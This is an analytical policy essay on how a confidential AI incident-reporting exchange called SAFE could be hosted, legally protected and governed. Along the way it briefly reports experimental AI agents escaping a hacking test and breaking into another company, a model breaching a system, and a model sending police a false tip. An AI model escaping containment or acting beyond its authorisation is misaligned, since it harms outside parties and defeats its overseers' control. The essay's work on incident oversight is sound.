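Separating the host from the regulator carries over well to AI, as do quick alerts and analysts who know the field. So does giving industry an advisory role. Aviation groups sit on a committee that advises NASA, but NASA runs the system. SAFE's draft reverses these roles, with industry making the decisions and public bodies observing.

The biggest difference is who reports. In a filing to the US government's budget office, NASA wrote that its reports come from individuals, not businesses. Filing a report helps protect a pilot's licence, and it does the employer little harm because NASA removes the employer's name. An AI company that files is describing its own failure. Laws in some places already require AI developers to report serious incidents, but no regulator offers them protection like the FAA's in return.

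Most airlines that run their own reporting programmes pass reports on to NASA. NASA warns that a company may be tempted to suppress information that makes it look bad or helps its competitors. A pilot who suspects this can still write to NASA directly. An AI exchange that accepted reports only from member companies would have no such check, so it would be sensible to let engineers report too. However, engineers have no licence to protect and may risk their jobs by filing.

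Removing names would also protect AI developers less than it protects pilots. A report about a misheard instruction could come from any of thousands of pilots. Only a few developers could have written a report about experimental agents escaping from a hacking test in July 2026, and anyone who followed the news would have guessed which one.

Aviation's rules would also have excluded the most serious events of that summer. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and NASA hands over reports of crimes and accidents with the names attached. It is unclear whether OpenAI's conduct was a crime, but the event was closer to an accident than to the slips that pilots usually report. The ASRS model suits reports of agents that tried and failed to get past a barrier. SAFE would collect those reports and reports of successful break-ins under the same promise of confidentiality.

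SAFE would have members preserve prompts, tool calls and other detailed records of an incident, whereas NASA throws away the original reports. If the host held those records, outsiders could ask an auditor to check its findings, but hackers and plaintiffs would know where to find them, and a leak or court order would do more damage. If each developer kept its own, a lost log would do more damage, and the host might not get the records when a finding went against that developer. Aviation has not had to make this choice, because a pilot's written account is usually the only record.

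### Four possible hosts

There are at least four kinds of organisation that could hold AI reports, and different people could put pressure on each.

| Host | Example | Who could press it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public agency without enforcement power | NASA, for aviation | The government and the regulator that pays | Cutting the budget, replacing the leadership, demanding reports |
| Independent non-profit | AI Incident Database | Donors and the companies in its entries | Withdrawing money, threatening to sue |
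| Industry consortium | SAFE | Its largest members | Leaving, withholding reports or staff |
| Intergovernmental body | OECD monitor | Member governments | Blocking budgets, protecting companies at home |

A consortium is the most exposed to pressure, because the firms that can influence the host are the firms in the reports. A public agency is better protected from vendors but less protected from politicians. In June 2025 the federal government asked for comments on how effective ASRS was, according to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. The review was ordinary and no sign of a threat, but it is a reminder that a public host lasts only as long as the government supports it.

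The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor look more independent, partly because they need little from companies. The first relies on public submissions and the second on automated monitoring, but according to *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), both mainly collect incidents the media have already reported, which are probably a small fraction of the total. This helps neutrality because a vendor cannot keep a case out by declining to report it, and neither host holds company secrets that could leak.

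But they cannot record what nobody has made public. Anthropic's earliest intrusion was not public for about three months. Justin Philip Flores noted under Accascina's essay on CircleID that Alibaba did describe its agent's escape, but as an anecdote in a much longer technical paper, and the media did not pick it up for months. Near misses that end inside a company will rarely appear. Press accounts also seldom include the logs an analyst would need to distinguish a configuration error from model misbehavior.

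Counts drawn from the press are also hard to interpret. AI incidents in the OECD's database rose almost 50 percent between April and October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). Some of that increase may come from more failures and some from journalists' growing interest, and we can't tell from the total how much is due to each.

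The databases also define and sort incidents differently, which makes them hard to compare, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out in its *Explainer for “An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting”*. It adds that the existing databases depend on volunteers and irregular donations. The AI Incident Database now also has corporate sponsors. Neither it nor the OECD has shown that it could hold thousands of confidential reports, which would take secure systems, lawyers and steady funding.

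### Proposals for a federal hub

Several American groups had proposed a government host before the events of July 2026. Croxton and colleagues wrote the most detailed plan, which the Federation of American Scientists published in June 2024. They proposed a voluntary AI Incident Reporting Hub, probably at NIST, the federal standards institute, at a cost of $10–25 million a year. Companies, researchers, whistleblowers and the public could all report, and could reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. Companies that let the hub share redacted versions of their reports would get fuller or earlier access to reports from others.

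The plan compares NIST to NASA because NIST does not enforce rules and works closely with industry. The hub's plans for sharing reports weaken this comparison. NASA will not give the FAA any information that would identify a reporter, except in cases involving crimes or accidents. The hub's staff could pass reports to the Departments of Commerce, Homeland Security and Defense, and share relevant incidents with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces rules against companies. The proposal says the government should limit retribution against those who report voluntarily, but a company's lawyer would want firmer protection.

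*Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, Robusto's memo for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes much the same proposal. Robusto also co-wrote the Federation's plan, so the two are hardly independent endorsements. The memo puts more weight on legislation, which could guarantee confidentiality and make the hub harder to abolish. It also cites NIST's AI safety consortium of nearly 300 organisations as a sign of good relations with industry. Those relations would encourage reporting, but the largest companies could also use them to pressure the host.

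CSET recommended combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting, with an independent agency to investigate significant incidents. It cited health care, where voluntary reporting had missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare, and transport, where investigation boards look for root causes. The proposal would separate collecting reports from investigating incidents, as aviation does by giving the first job to NASA and the second to accident investigators.

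The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, also favours a mix. Caroline Jeanmarie, who directs its US work, told Bloomberg Government that companies should have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, but that reporting near misses could be voluntary. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, replied that a sweeping requirement would burden developers and collect information of little use. He preferred a focus on critical incidents and warned that reporting could invite lawsuits. Jeanmarie thinks reporting would reduce the legal risk, because a company that had learned from others' incidents could show a court that it had acted reasonably. That may help careful companies, but it won't reassure a company being sued over a failure described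 in its own report.

McGregor suggests that governments start with security incidents. Officials have long collected security data and few people object to it, whereas a catalogue of harms could increase the liability of powerful companies. He wrote in June 2026, just after members of Congress introduced H.R. 9333, a bill to define the terms and open a path to federal reporting. An official at the Department of War is now designing the federal process. The department does not regulate AI developers, but it buys from them, so it would be a less neutral recipient than NASA.

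### An international public host

A developer in France or China might also see a US agency as partial. That strengthens Accascina's complaint that SAFE's draft names no international public institution. He argues in his CircleID essay that such institutions could bring universal membership, public legitimacy and reach into the countries where he expects the harms of AI to concentrate. A company in one of those countries might run the same agents as a bank in New York but have no seat in any exchange.

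He does not ask a UN body to hold the reports, but he wants the countries represented in SAFE to have fair access to the pilot. He also tells the international institutions to stop making speeches and formally request SAFE's aggregated lessons, and to offer in return to spread those lessons and train people in countries with less expertise.

Accascina accepts the objection that industry builds faster, and he thinks SAFE's drafters should keep going. Aviation's experience makes speed a less decisive argument. The FAA had its first scheme running within five months of the TWA crash, but few people trusted it. The version that worked took more than sixteen months. SAFE also started quickly, but there was no sign of a report by October 2026.

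If an intergovernmental body hosted the database, governments would have to agree on its rules, and some of them own, fund or depend on the companies that would be reporting. Aviation never built a single world database of confidential reports. Instead, the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, has standards for voluntary reporting systems that each member state sets up. Britain started one in 1982, Canada in 1985 and Brazil in 1997. The people who run these systems have had an international group since 1989.

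AI could follow the same pattern, with national hosts that use common categories and exchange findings after removing names. No single government or vendor would control every report. The weak point would be that a developer operating in many countries could choose the most accommodating host. An airline pilot reporting a mistake has no reason to do this.

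## Who must report, and what protects them

Membership rules and legal risk determine which reports reach a host, so they can bias its findings before its board votes on anything.

Suppose open-weight and proprietary developers each had 100 incidents in a year. If most open-weight developers belonged to an exchange and most proprietary developers did not, the exchange might receive 80 reports about open-weight models and 20 about proprietary ones. An honest analyst who counted the reports would wrongly conclude that open-weight models failed four times as often.

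SAFE could have the opposite bias, because a company that stays out can still appear in its victims' reports, as OpenAI could have appeared in Hugging Face's account of the July intrusion. Incidents that stayed inside OpenAI would be missing. In TechRadar, Mitiga's co-founder estimates that about half of the incidents that four large developers disclosed between July and October reached an outside party, so nobody outside those companies could have reported the rest.

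Joining does not guarantee useful reports either. A member could report only the cases it had already published, and the exchange would look active without adding any new information. Its lawyers might well recommend this, because regulators and prosecutors could also use a candid report, as Hoefer points out.

Late reports also distort the findings. According to the TechRadar article, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents breached a system there, and Google took about four months to confirm a May breach by its Gemini model. An exchange that published its first-half findings in July would have missed the Google case.

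### How an ISAC works

Companies share security information through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), most of which serve one sector, such as finance, water or health care. Financial firms opened theirs, FS-ISAC, in 1999, after the US government encouraged industries to set up ISACs.

A bank that joins FS-ISAC agrees in writing to keep what it learns confidential and pays annual dues, which rise with its size. If the bank then receives a fraudulent email carrying malicious software, it can send FS-ISAC the sender's address and a copy of the software, either under its own name or anonymously. FS-ISAC's analysts check them, compare them with other members' reports and send out an alert. The alert carries a colour code from the Traffic Light Protocol, which sets how far recipients may share it, from red (only the people who received it) to clear (anyone). Other banks can then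 block the address, perhaps before the email reaches them.

Anonymity seems to have discouraged sharing among banks in FS-ISAC's early days. Denise Anderson, who runs the health sector's ISAC, told a security conference that banks were reluctant to put their names to what they shared, which made others less willing to share. She said the centre made sharing easier, and when members "actually saw who was sharing, they shared more" (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). This is one person's recollection, without figures, but it suggests that an AI exchange should consider hiding contributors' names from the public while showing them to members. AI developers might still hesitate, because their rivals would know whose model had failed.

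ISAC members also benefit quickly from taking part. In 2012, Anderson recalled, Iran-linked hackers attacking US banks knocked out a small Midwestern bank by mistake because it shared a name with a large institution. Other FS-ISAC members sent staff to help it restart. A developer that reported an agent's escape would mostly help others, at least until its rivals also reported their incidents.

Gaps in membership also matter less to an ISAC. A warning that an address is sending malicious software is true whichever banks have joined, while a finding that one kind of model escapes its controls more often than another may be false if certain developers are missing. An AI exchange could therefore issue reliable warnings fairly early, but it would need much broader membership before anyone should trust its comparisons.

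### The planned AI-ISAC

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the Department of Homeland Security to set up an ISAC for AI, working with the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the White House's cyber director. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC built around a technology instead of a sector. It would probably help AI companies exchange information about threats such as autonomous malware and weaknesses in models, and brief the government on them.

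In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, said the AI-ISAC was still only a "pre-decisional memo" with several options and no launch date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He wanted to avoid duplicating what private groups already did, and to design the centre well enough that the industry would not later feel it needed a parallel one. Six months later the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed SAFE, which is arguably such a group. There was still no sign of the AI-ISAC by the autumn.

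In June 2026 President Trump ordered the creation of a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that AI systems discover. It opened on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle and is run by the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War. Gold Eagle checks vulnerability reports, removes duplicates and coordinates repairs. Participation is voluntary, according to Mondaq's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* notes that companies should still report active incidents through the existing channels, so an agent's escape would be reported there rather than to Gold Eagle.

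Outsiders also cannot tell whether one industry segment predominates in Gold Eagle, because they have no list of its members. The White House's cyber director said that the group included developers of open-source models but did not name them, according to Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*.

CISA's own position may have weakened since February. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports that the White House has not mentioned CISA in its public statements about the task force, and that experts think the task force could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators without CISA. ISACs already serve those operators.

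IT-ISAC, the information technology sector's centre, thinks the government doesn't need a new centre for AI. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has created a separate ISAC for phishing or malware. An ISAC ought to look at all the threats its members face and tell them which matter most. Existing centres also know their own sectors, exchange information through a national council, and have secure ways of receiving intelligence from the government. If the government knows of an AI threat, it can already tell them.

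IT-ISAC has an interest in the matter, since a new centre might compete with it for members and attention, but its argument is sound for attacks that use AI. A hospital that receives a fake video call from its finance director needs much the same help whether a criminal or a computer wrote the script. The argument works less well for incidents like those of July 2026, in which the intruder was a developer's own experimental agent. The most useful report would come from the developer and explain how its controls had failed. If agents built on the same model misbehaved at a bank and a hospital, the two would report to different ISACs, and somebody would have to notice the connection.

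### What the leading developers share with each other

Several of the companies missing from SAFE already have their own arrangement for sharing information. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In 2025, the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share safety and security information.

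*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from NIST, the US standards institute, describes what the arrangement covers. Members share information about weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), and about threats, such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model. They also share information about dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or advanced hacking.

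An agent that breaks into another company doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. A member could describe the July intrusion as evidence of advanced hacking ability without saying much about why its containment failed. The Forum can still be useful, because a developer that learns of a new jailbreak can test its own models for it the same day, and all members have an interest in fixing such vulnerabilities.

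The Forum's weakness as a neutral database is that it admits only companies that develop and deploy frontier models. Hugging Face, which mainly distributes other companies' models, was not a member when the agreement was signed, and neither were the banks and hospitals that use AI agents. If members exchanged lessons from the July intrusion, they could have done so without Hugging Face, the company that fellow members' agents had broken into. Microsoft belongs to both the Forum and the Open Secure AI Alliance and could in principle carry lessons between them, but its confidentiality promises would limit what it could share.

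### The legal shields

Rivals that exchange confidential information risk breaking competition law, and they may face lawsuits over what they disclose. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces these risks for information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Of 2015 Lapses* and Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) describe the main protections:

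- Nobody can successfully sue a company for monitoring its own systems, or for sharing threat information, if the company followed the Act.
- Companies can exchange threat information and defences without violating antitrust law.
- Members of the public cannot use freedom-of-information laws to obtain what a company shared with the government.
- Regulators face limits on how they may use that information.
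- A company that shares information with the government does not thereby lose attorney-client privilege, which keeps its communications with its lawyers confidential.

The Act also overrides conflicting state laws. It does not require companies to share information or to act on what they receive.

These protections cover sharing information about an incident, but not the incident itself. If Hugging Face had sued OpenAI over the July intrusion, the Act would not have given OpenAI a defence for having warned other companies, and Hugging Face's lawyers could still have asked for OpenAI's internal records. The provision on privilege applies to sharing with the federal government, so a company that sent its lawyers' analysis to a private exchange such as SAFE might lose the privilege.

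### Are the shields still in force?

The protections in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 were still in force at the beginning of December 2026, but were due to expire within days. Congress passed the Act for ten years and has since renewed it for a few months at a time. Most of these dates come from Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026) and MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026).

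| When Congress acted | Situation at the time | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | New law | 30 September 2025 |
| Late 2025 | Act had lapsed during a government shutdown | 30 January 2026 |
| February 2026 | Act had lapsed again | 30 September 2026 |
| September 2026 | Act was about to lapse | 11 December 2026 |

Most people involved seem to want a longer extension of the cyber information-sharing law. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) describes Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, as the obstacle to an otherwise bipartisan effort. Paul wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

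The House's version of the annual defence bill includes an extension to 2035, and 35 business associations asked Congress in November to keep it. On 3 December, Senate majority leader John Thune took the first procedural step towards a bill that would fund the government and might also include the defence bill. Richman (2026) reported in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill* that negotiators had not released the text. It was unclear whether the extension would survive.

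The February renewal applied retroactively, and Wiley Rein reads it as covering the period since the original expiry. But a company deciding in October 2025 whether to share information could not have known that Congress would do this. The same uncertainty would be awkward for SAFE, whose reporting timetable runs for 90 days. If a member reported an incident on 1 November 2026, its 90-day update would be due on 30 January 2027, seven weeks after the current expiry date. Information that companies share before a lapse stays protected, so the first report would be safer than the update, which is likely to contain more detail.

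### Would the Act cover an AI incident?

The Act would cover some of the information in some reports. It protects "cyber threat indicators", roughly the technical details that identify a threat to a computer system, and "defensive measures", which detect or stop one. Its definition of a threat does not require a human to be behind it, so the software flaw through which OpenAI's agents reached the internet, and the techniques they used against Hugging Face, would probably qualify.

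SAFE would ask for much more, including records of human approvals. A record that an engineer approved a test with weaker safeguards would be useful to other developers, but it probably doesn't count as a technical detail of a threat. A company might have to split its report into protected and unprotected parts, and its lawyers would be tempted to leave out the unprotected ones.

The Act would not cover incidents that threaten no computer system, so it would protect few reports of them, if any. Anthropic's false homicide tip, for example, misled the police without harming their computers. Other examples are deepfake fraud, a discriminatory hiring tool, dangerous medical advice and some of the control incidents described in the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance's examples outside cybersecurity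 include an agent that moves physical equipment, contacts outsiders or makes payments without authorisation.

Renewing the law would not obviously fix this. MeriTalk reports that the House bill would add a definition of AI and address the use of AI for cybersecurity. Both changes concern AI as a tool for defenders, and MeriTalk mentions no provision that would protect a company that described its own agent's misconduct.

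An exchange could try to fill the gap with a contract in which members promise to keep one another's reports confidential and not use them in court. That would help with rivals who had signed, but it would not bind a regulator or an injured outsider. Companies could also have lawyers direct their investigations so that the results stay privileged. The National Law Review recommends considering this because the October guidance does not address privilege. This is sensible for any one company, but if every company did it, the exchange would receive rather thin reports.

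### Reporting duties in law

Legal duties can reach companies that would never report voluntarily. The NIST workshop slides distinguish information sharing, which is continuous and goes in several directions, from incident reporting, in which a company normally sends an authority a formal notice by a deadline. Information sharing can include tentative observations about near misses. Incident reporting works better for serious events that a company would prefer to keep quiet.

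| Law | Who reports | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Duty since August 2025; EU enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of AI for uses such as hiring or medical devices | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
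| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act | Operators of critical infrastructure | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a ransom payment | Awaiting a final rule |

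The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents without undue delay. The code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, gives them two days to make an initial report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. The deadline runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July, so under the five-day rule its report would have been due by 26 July at the latest, assuming that the code covers an unreleased model. Meta declined to sign the code, but the Act's reporting duty still applies to it.

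California defines serious incidents more narrowly. SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents", most of which involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it. California officials placed the July intrusion below their threshold, probably because it injured nobody. New York's law largely follows California's but sets a shorter deadline, so it would probably produce faster reports but not many more of them.

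The federal position is unsettled. According to Hoefer, the White House's AI task force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and an official is now designing the process. It is not clear what would happen to a developer that refused. The guidance from the three agencies offers a voluntary way to report both incidents and near misses.

California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but a developer that files one may still be sued over the incident. The state also protects certain employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk with the authorities or with people inside the company. That protection doesn't cover an engineer who writes to a private exchange, so SAFE could not rely on it if it accepted reports from individuals.

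Congress gave companies more protection in its 2022 law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. Under that law, a plaintiff cannot use a company's report to the government as evidence but can still prove the same facts from other records. This seems a reasonable compromise for AI too, because it would let companies write frankly without taking away anyone's claim for damages. But the law is not yet in operation. CISA sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, after missing its September target, and the review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026).

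### Using compulsory reports to check voluntary ones

A regulator's records could show whether members of a voluntary exchange were withholding incidents. From 2027, California's emergency services office must publish an annual summary, without names, of the incident reports it receives. Suppose a summary counted six incidents and SAFE had received only two reports that met California's definition. The total alone would not show whether members had kept some of the other four from SAFE or the developers involved had never joined.

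SAFE could find out by requiring members to send it a copy of every incident report they file with an authority. Each member could also sign an annual statement that it had done so, and could allow the authority to confirm the number of reports without revealing their contents. If a member had sent three reports to the state but only one to SAFE, SAFE would be able to see the difference without an investigation, and the member would have to explain it.

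The check would work only for incidents that the laws cover. California would not have received a report on the intrusion that led to SAFE, and most near misses fall below every threshold in the table. Hoefer notes that the think tank GovAI has recommended extending mandatory reporting to near misses. This would make the comparison more useful, but companies could respond by defining a near miss as narrowly as possible. For incidents that affect an outside party, the victims' reports would be a better check, because a victim has no reason to protect the developer.

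Compulsory reporting could also make companies more nervous about a voluntary exchange. If SAFE's analysts noticed that an unexplained intrusion at one member matched the behaviour of another member's agent, and told the agent's developer, the EU's five-day period would begin once the developer knew that its model was involved. Some developers might prefer not to be told. The NIST workshop slides list inadvertently triggering reporting obligations as a design mistake in information-sharing schemes.

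An exchange could avoid the problem by not telling developers what it suspected, but that would defeat much of its purpose. It would be better for authorities and the exchange to accept the same form, so that a developer alerted by the exchange could file both reports at once. The October guidance already calls for developers to complete any compulsory reporting before they share anything voluntarily, and with a common form the voluntary report would at least not need a new round of legal review.

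## Who sits on the board and how votes are counted

A group of members that controlled the votes could slant an exchange's findings, even if the exchange received every report. SAFE still has to make many seemingly minor choices about its board, such as how many directors must attend a meeting, and any of them can decide a disputed vote.

### Separating money from findings

An exchange needs a board to approve the budget, hire the director, sign contracts and admit members. Companies that pay for the exchange will reasonably expect seats on the board. The exchange also needs people to approve the conclusions that analysts draw from the reports. If the board did this too, a board member who feared losing a large sponsor could be voting on a finding about that sponsor.

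A separate findings committee would reduce the problem only if the board could not influence the committee by other means. A board that can dismiss committee members at will, or cut their staff halfway through a case, has a lot of control over the result. The exchange's charter could give committee members fixed terms, allow the board to remove them only for misconduct, and bar anyone from sitting on both bodies.

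The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development and is unrelated to the Open Secure AI Alliance, has partly adopted this separation. It consists of two non-profits, a charity for research and education and a trade association for lobbying and commercial standards. Each has a board for finance and legal matters. One steering committee oversees strategy for the whole programme, and project leaders make daily decisions.

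SAFE could keep the incident exchange apart from the Open Secure AI Alliance's campaign for open models by putting the exchange in a charity with its own directors and the campaign in a trade association.

The AI Alliance's governance arrangement would be too loose for a shared incident database. It calls its two entities "closely linked", and their boards or delegates decide which of the main projects join and leave. Its members are organisations that have committed to be anchor sponsors of a major part of the programme, so sponsors govern it. Its published summary of these rules omits the number of seats, the length of terms and the voting rules. The AI Alliance also bans confidential information from all its projects, partly to comply with competition law. An incident exchange could not ban confidential information, so it would need a rule that its directors never see the raw reports.

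### Dividing the seats

Segment seats fix in advance how many votes each kind of company gets, however many of them join. A nine-seat board might look like this:

| Segment | Seats |
|---|---|
| Proprietary developers | 2 |
| Open-weight developers and distributors | 2 |
| Chip makers and cloud providers | 1 |
| Security vendors | 1 |
| Businesses that use AI | 1 |
| Public members | 2 |

The segments that SAFE's five lead drafters come from would hold four of the nine seats, so they would need at least one other vote to reach a majority of five.

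This protection would fail if the proprietary developers stayed away and the board counted only filled seats, because the same four votes would then be a majority of seven. The board could prevent this by always requiring five votes in favour, even when seats were empty. That would make decisions harder, but it would also give the board a reason to recruit the missing companies.

Sorting the companies into segments would cause arguments. Google, for example, sells access to proprietary models, has released open-weight ones, rents out computing power and helps design its own chips. A rule based on where a company earns most of its money would class Google as an advertising firm. Letting each company choose one segment when it joins, with an outsider settling disputes, would probably be simpler. Each company would keep its segment for several years so that it couldn't move to whichever one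 had the easiest election.

Businesses that use AI deserve a seat because incidents harm them and they mostly want to hear about new ones. But they are not always neutral. BlackRock, an Alliance member, uses AI in its business but also manages funds that own shares in Nvidia and several of Nvidia's competitors. A hospital or a small bank might be a better choice, though it would have fewer staff to spare for meetings.

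If industry directors appoint the board's public members, they will tend to pick people they find agreeable. Universities, consumer groups or an international body could each appoint one instead. SAFE plans to limit governments and standards bodies to observing, but an independent researcher or a patient advocate could still have a vote.

### Measuring voting power

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. The Banzhaf index measures how often a member's vote decides the outcome. For each member, it counts the combinations of other members' votes in which a motion passes with that member's support and fails without it. The index is this count divided by the sum of the counts for all members.

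Suppose the five companies that led the drafting of SAFE (Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face) each had one vote on a committee, and a motion needed three votes to pass. The four companies other than Cisco could vote in 16 ways, and Cisco's vote would decide the outcome in the six where exactly two of them were in favour. The same is true of every member, so each would have six of the 30 decisive cases, or 20 percent of the voting power.

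If Nvidia owns Hugging Face and casts both votes, it decides the outcome whenever the other three companies disagree with one another, which happens in six of the eight ways they can vote. Cisco then decides the outcome in only two cases, when Nvidia is in favour and CrowdStrike and Red Hat are against, or the reverse. CrowdStrike and Red Hat are each decisive in two cases as well. Nvidia therefore has six of the 12 decisive cases, which gives it 50 percent of the voting power with 40 percent of the votes.

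Raising the threshold to four votes would lower Nvidia's index to 40 percent, the same as its share of the votes, because Nvidia would decide the outcome in four cases and each of the others in two. But Nvidia could then block any decision alone, since the other three companies have only three votes between them.

| Arrangement | Votes needed | Nvidia's share of votes | Nvidia's power | Can Nvidia block alone? |
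|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent members | 3 of 5 | 20% | 20% | No |
| Nvidia and Hugging Face under one owner | 3 of 5 | 40% | 50% | No |
| Nvidia and Hugging Face under one owner | 4 of 5 | 40% | 40% | Yes |
| One vote for each owner | 3 of 4 | 25% | 25% | No |

If the committee were approving findings, Nvidia's veto would matter more than the index, because a company whose product has failed usually has more need to stop a finding than to push one through. One alternative is to let a finding drafted by the analysts stand unless four of the five votes are against it. Nvidia could then no longer block a finding alone, but it could protect any finding the analysts had drafted about a rival, because the others would not have four votes. Limiting each owner to one vote avoids both problems.

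The Banzhaf index assumes that members vote independently and are equally likely to vote for or against. Companies in the same segment probably don't vote that way. If Nvidia, Red Hat and Hugging Face voted together on a question about open models, they would have three of the five votes, and Cisco and CrowdStrike could not affect the result.

A larger board doesn't remove the problem. If four of nine directors always vote together and five votes are enough to pass a decision, the four have 75 percent of the power. The charter of the Linux Foundation's Agent Name Service caps one company at just under half of the steering seats, which would allow it to hold those four. Three directors who always vote together would have about 45 percent of the power, still more than their third of the seats.

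Giving votes in proportion to membership dues would be worse. Banzhaf became known for analyzing the county board of Nassau, New York, whose members had 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes in the 1960s, with 16 needed to pass a motion. Any two of the three largest members could pass any motion, while the other three had five votes between them and could never change a result. Smaller members of an AI exchange could likewise pay for votes that had no effect.

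### Why a cap must count owners

Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) put the price of Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face at $12.93 billion. The deal had not closed by mid-November, and the companies expected to complete it in the first half of 2027, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026). NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reported that the US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia gain control of a basic distribution point for AI. Such questions are routine in large mergers and do not mean the department will oppose this one.

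Under a limit of one seat per company, Hugging Face and its buyer could each hold a seat even after the purchase closes, because Hugging Face could remain a separate company with its own name, staff and membership. The limit has to apply to the ultimate owner. Linux Foundation project charters commonly do something similar, treating companies as related when one owns more than half of another or a third company owns more than half of both. Under that test, Red Hat and its owner IBM would count as one member today.

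Suppose IBM joined the five drafters as a sixth member and a motion needed four of the six votes. Once Nvidia completed its purchase, Nvidia and IBM would have two votes each. Together they could pass any motion over the objections of Cisco and CrowdStrike, even though six companies would be listed as members.

The majority-ownership test would still treat Nvidia and Hugging Face as independent until the purchase closes, many months after they agreed to merge. One argument for this is that competition law generally requires merging companies to act separately until they complete the deal, so Nvidia should not be telling Hugging Face how to vote. But Hugging Face's managers may favor Nvidia anyway, because they know it is likely to be their next employer. The exchange could suspend one of the two votes on the day the companies sign the deal and restore it if the deal collapses. This would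 be better than giving them one joint vote, which would force them to coordinate before the law allows it.

Smaller stakes are harder to deal with. NDTV reports that Nvidia also backs OpenAI and Anthropic, and Mint mentions a $6 billion deal between Nvidia and Poolside, a developer of AI for coding. If OpenAI and Anthropic joined SAFE, it would be wrong to treat them as controlled by Nvidia, because in September the heads of both companies were calling for a slower pace while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called warnings about AI irresponsible. It would be enough to publish every member's large investments in other members so that outsiders can look for patterns in the votes.

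A rule is a stronger safeguard than promises from current managers. Nvidia has said that Hugging Face would continue to work with various chip, cloud and AI providers. Huang, who had championed open models, then resigned in November. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, pledged to keep fighting for open-source AI, but he may end up answering to someone Nvidia has not yet appointed.

### Terms, attendance and supermajorities

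Fixed, staggered terms make a sudden takeover difficult. If nine directors serve three-year terms and three seats come up for election each year, a group starting with no seats needs at least two elections to win a majority. Term limits should apply to a director's employer as well as to the director. Otherwise, when one Cisco engineer reaches the limit, another can take the seat.

The first board needs its own rules because it will probably write the definitions that everyone else inherits. A cap like the Agent Name Service's, which starts only after the first election, would not restrain it. Accascina expects the categories to become fixed during SAFE's pilot phase, which might also come before any election. SAFE could limit its founding directors to one year and let their definitions expire unless the elected board readopts them.

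Expiry is important because supermajority requirements protect existing rules. Suppose that changing the list of reportable events took six of nine votes. The drafters' segments would hold four seats on the nine-seat board described earlier, so they could keep the list the drafters wrote in August 2026 even if all five other directors wanted to amend it. A six-vote rule would be more reasonable for future changes if the elected board had first approved the original list by the same margin.

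A quorum, the number of directors who must be present for a valid vote, can undermine the other rules. If the quorum is five of nine directors and a majority of those present decides, three directors can pass a motion. They could do so at a meeting held at short notice or during the summer holidays. Requiring a director from every segment to attend would prevent this, but a segment could then block a decision by not attending. One solution is to require every segment at the first meeting and, if any is absent, to hold a second meeting a week or two later with the ordinary quorum.

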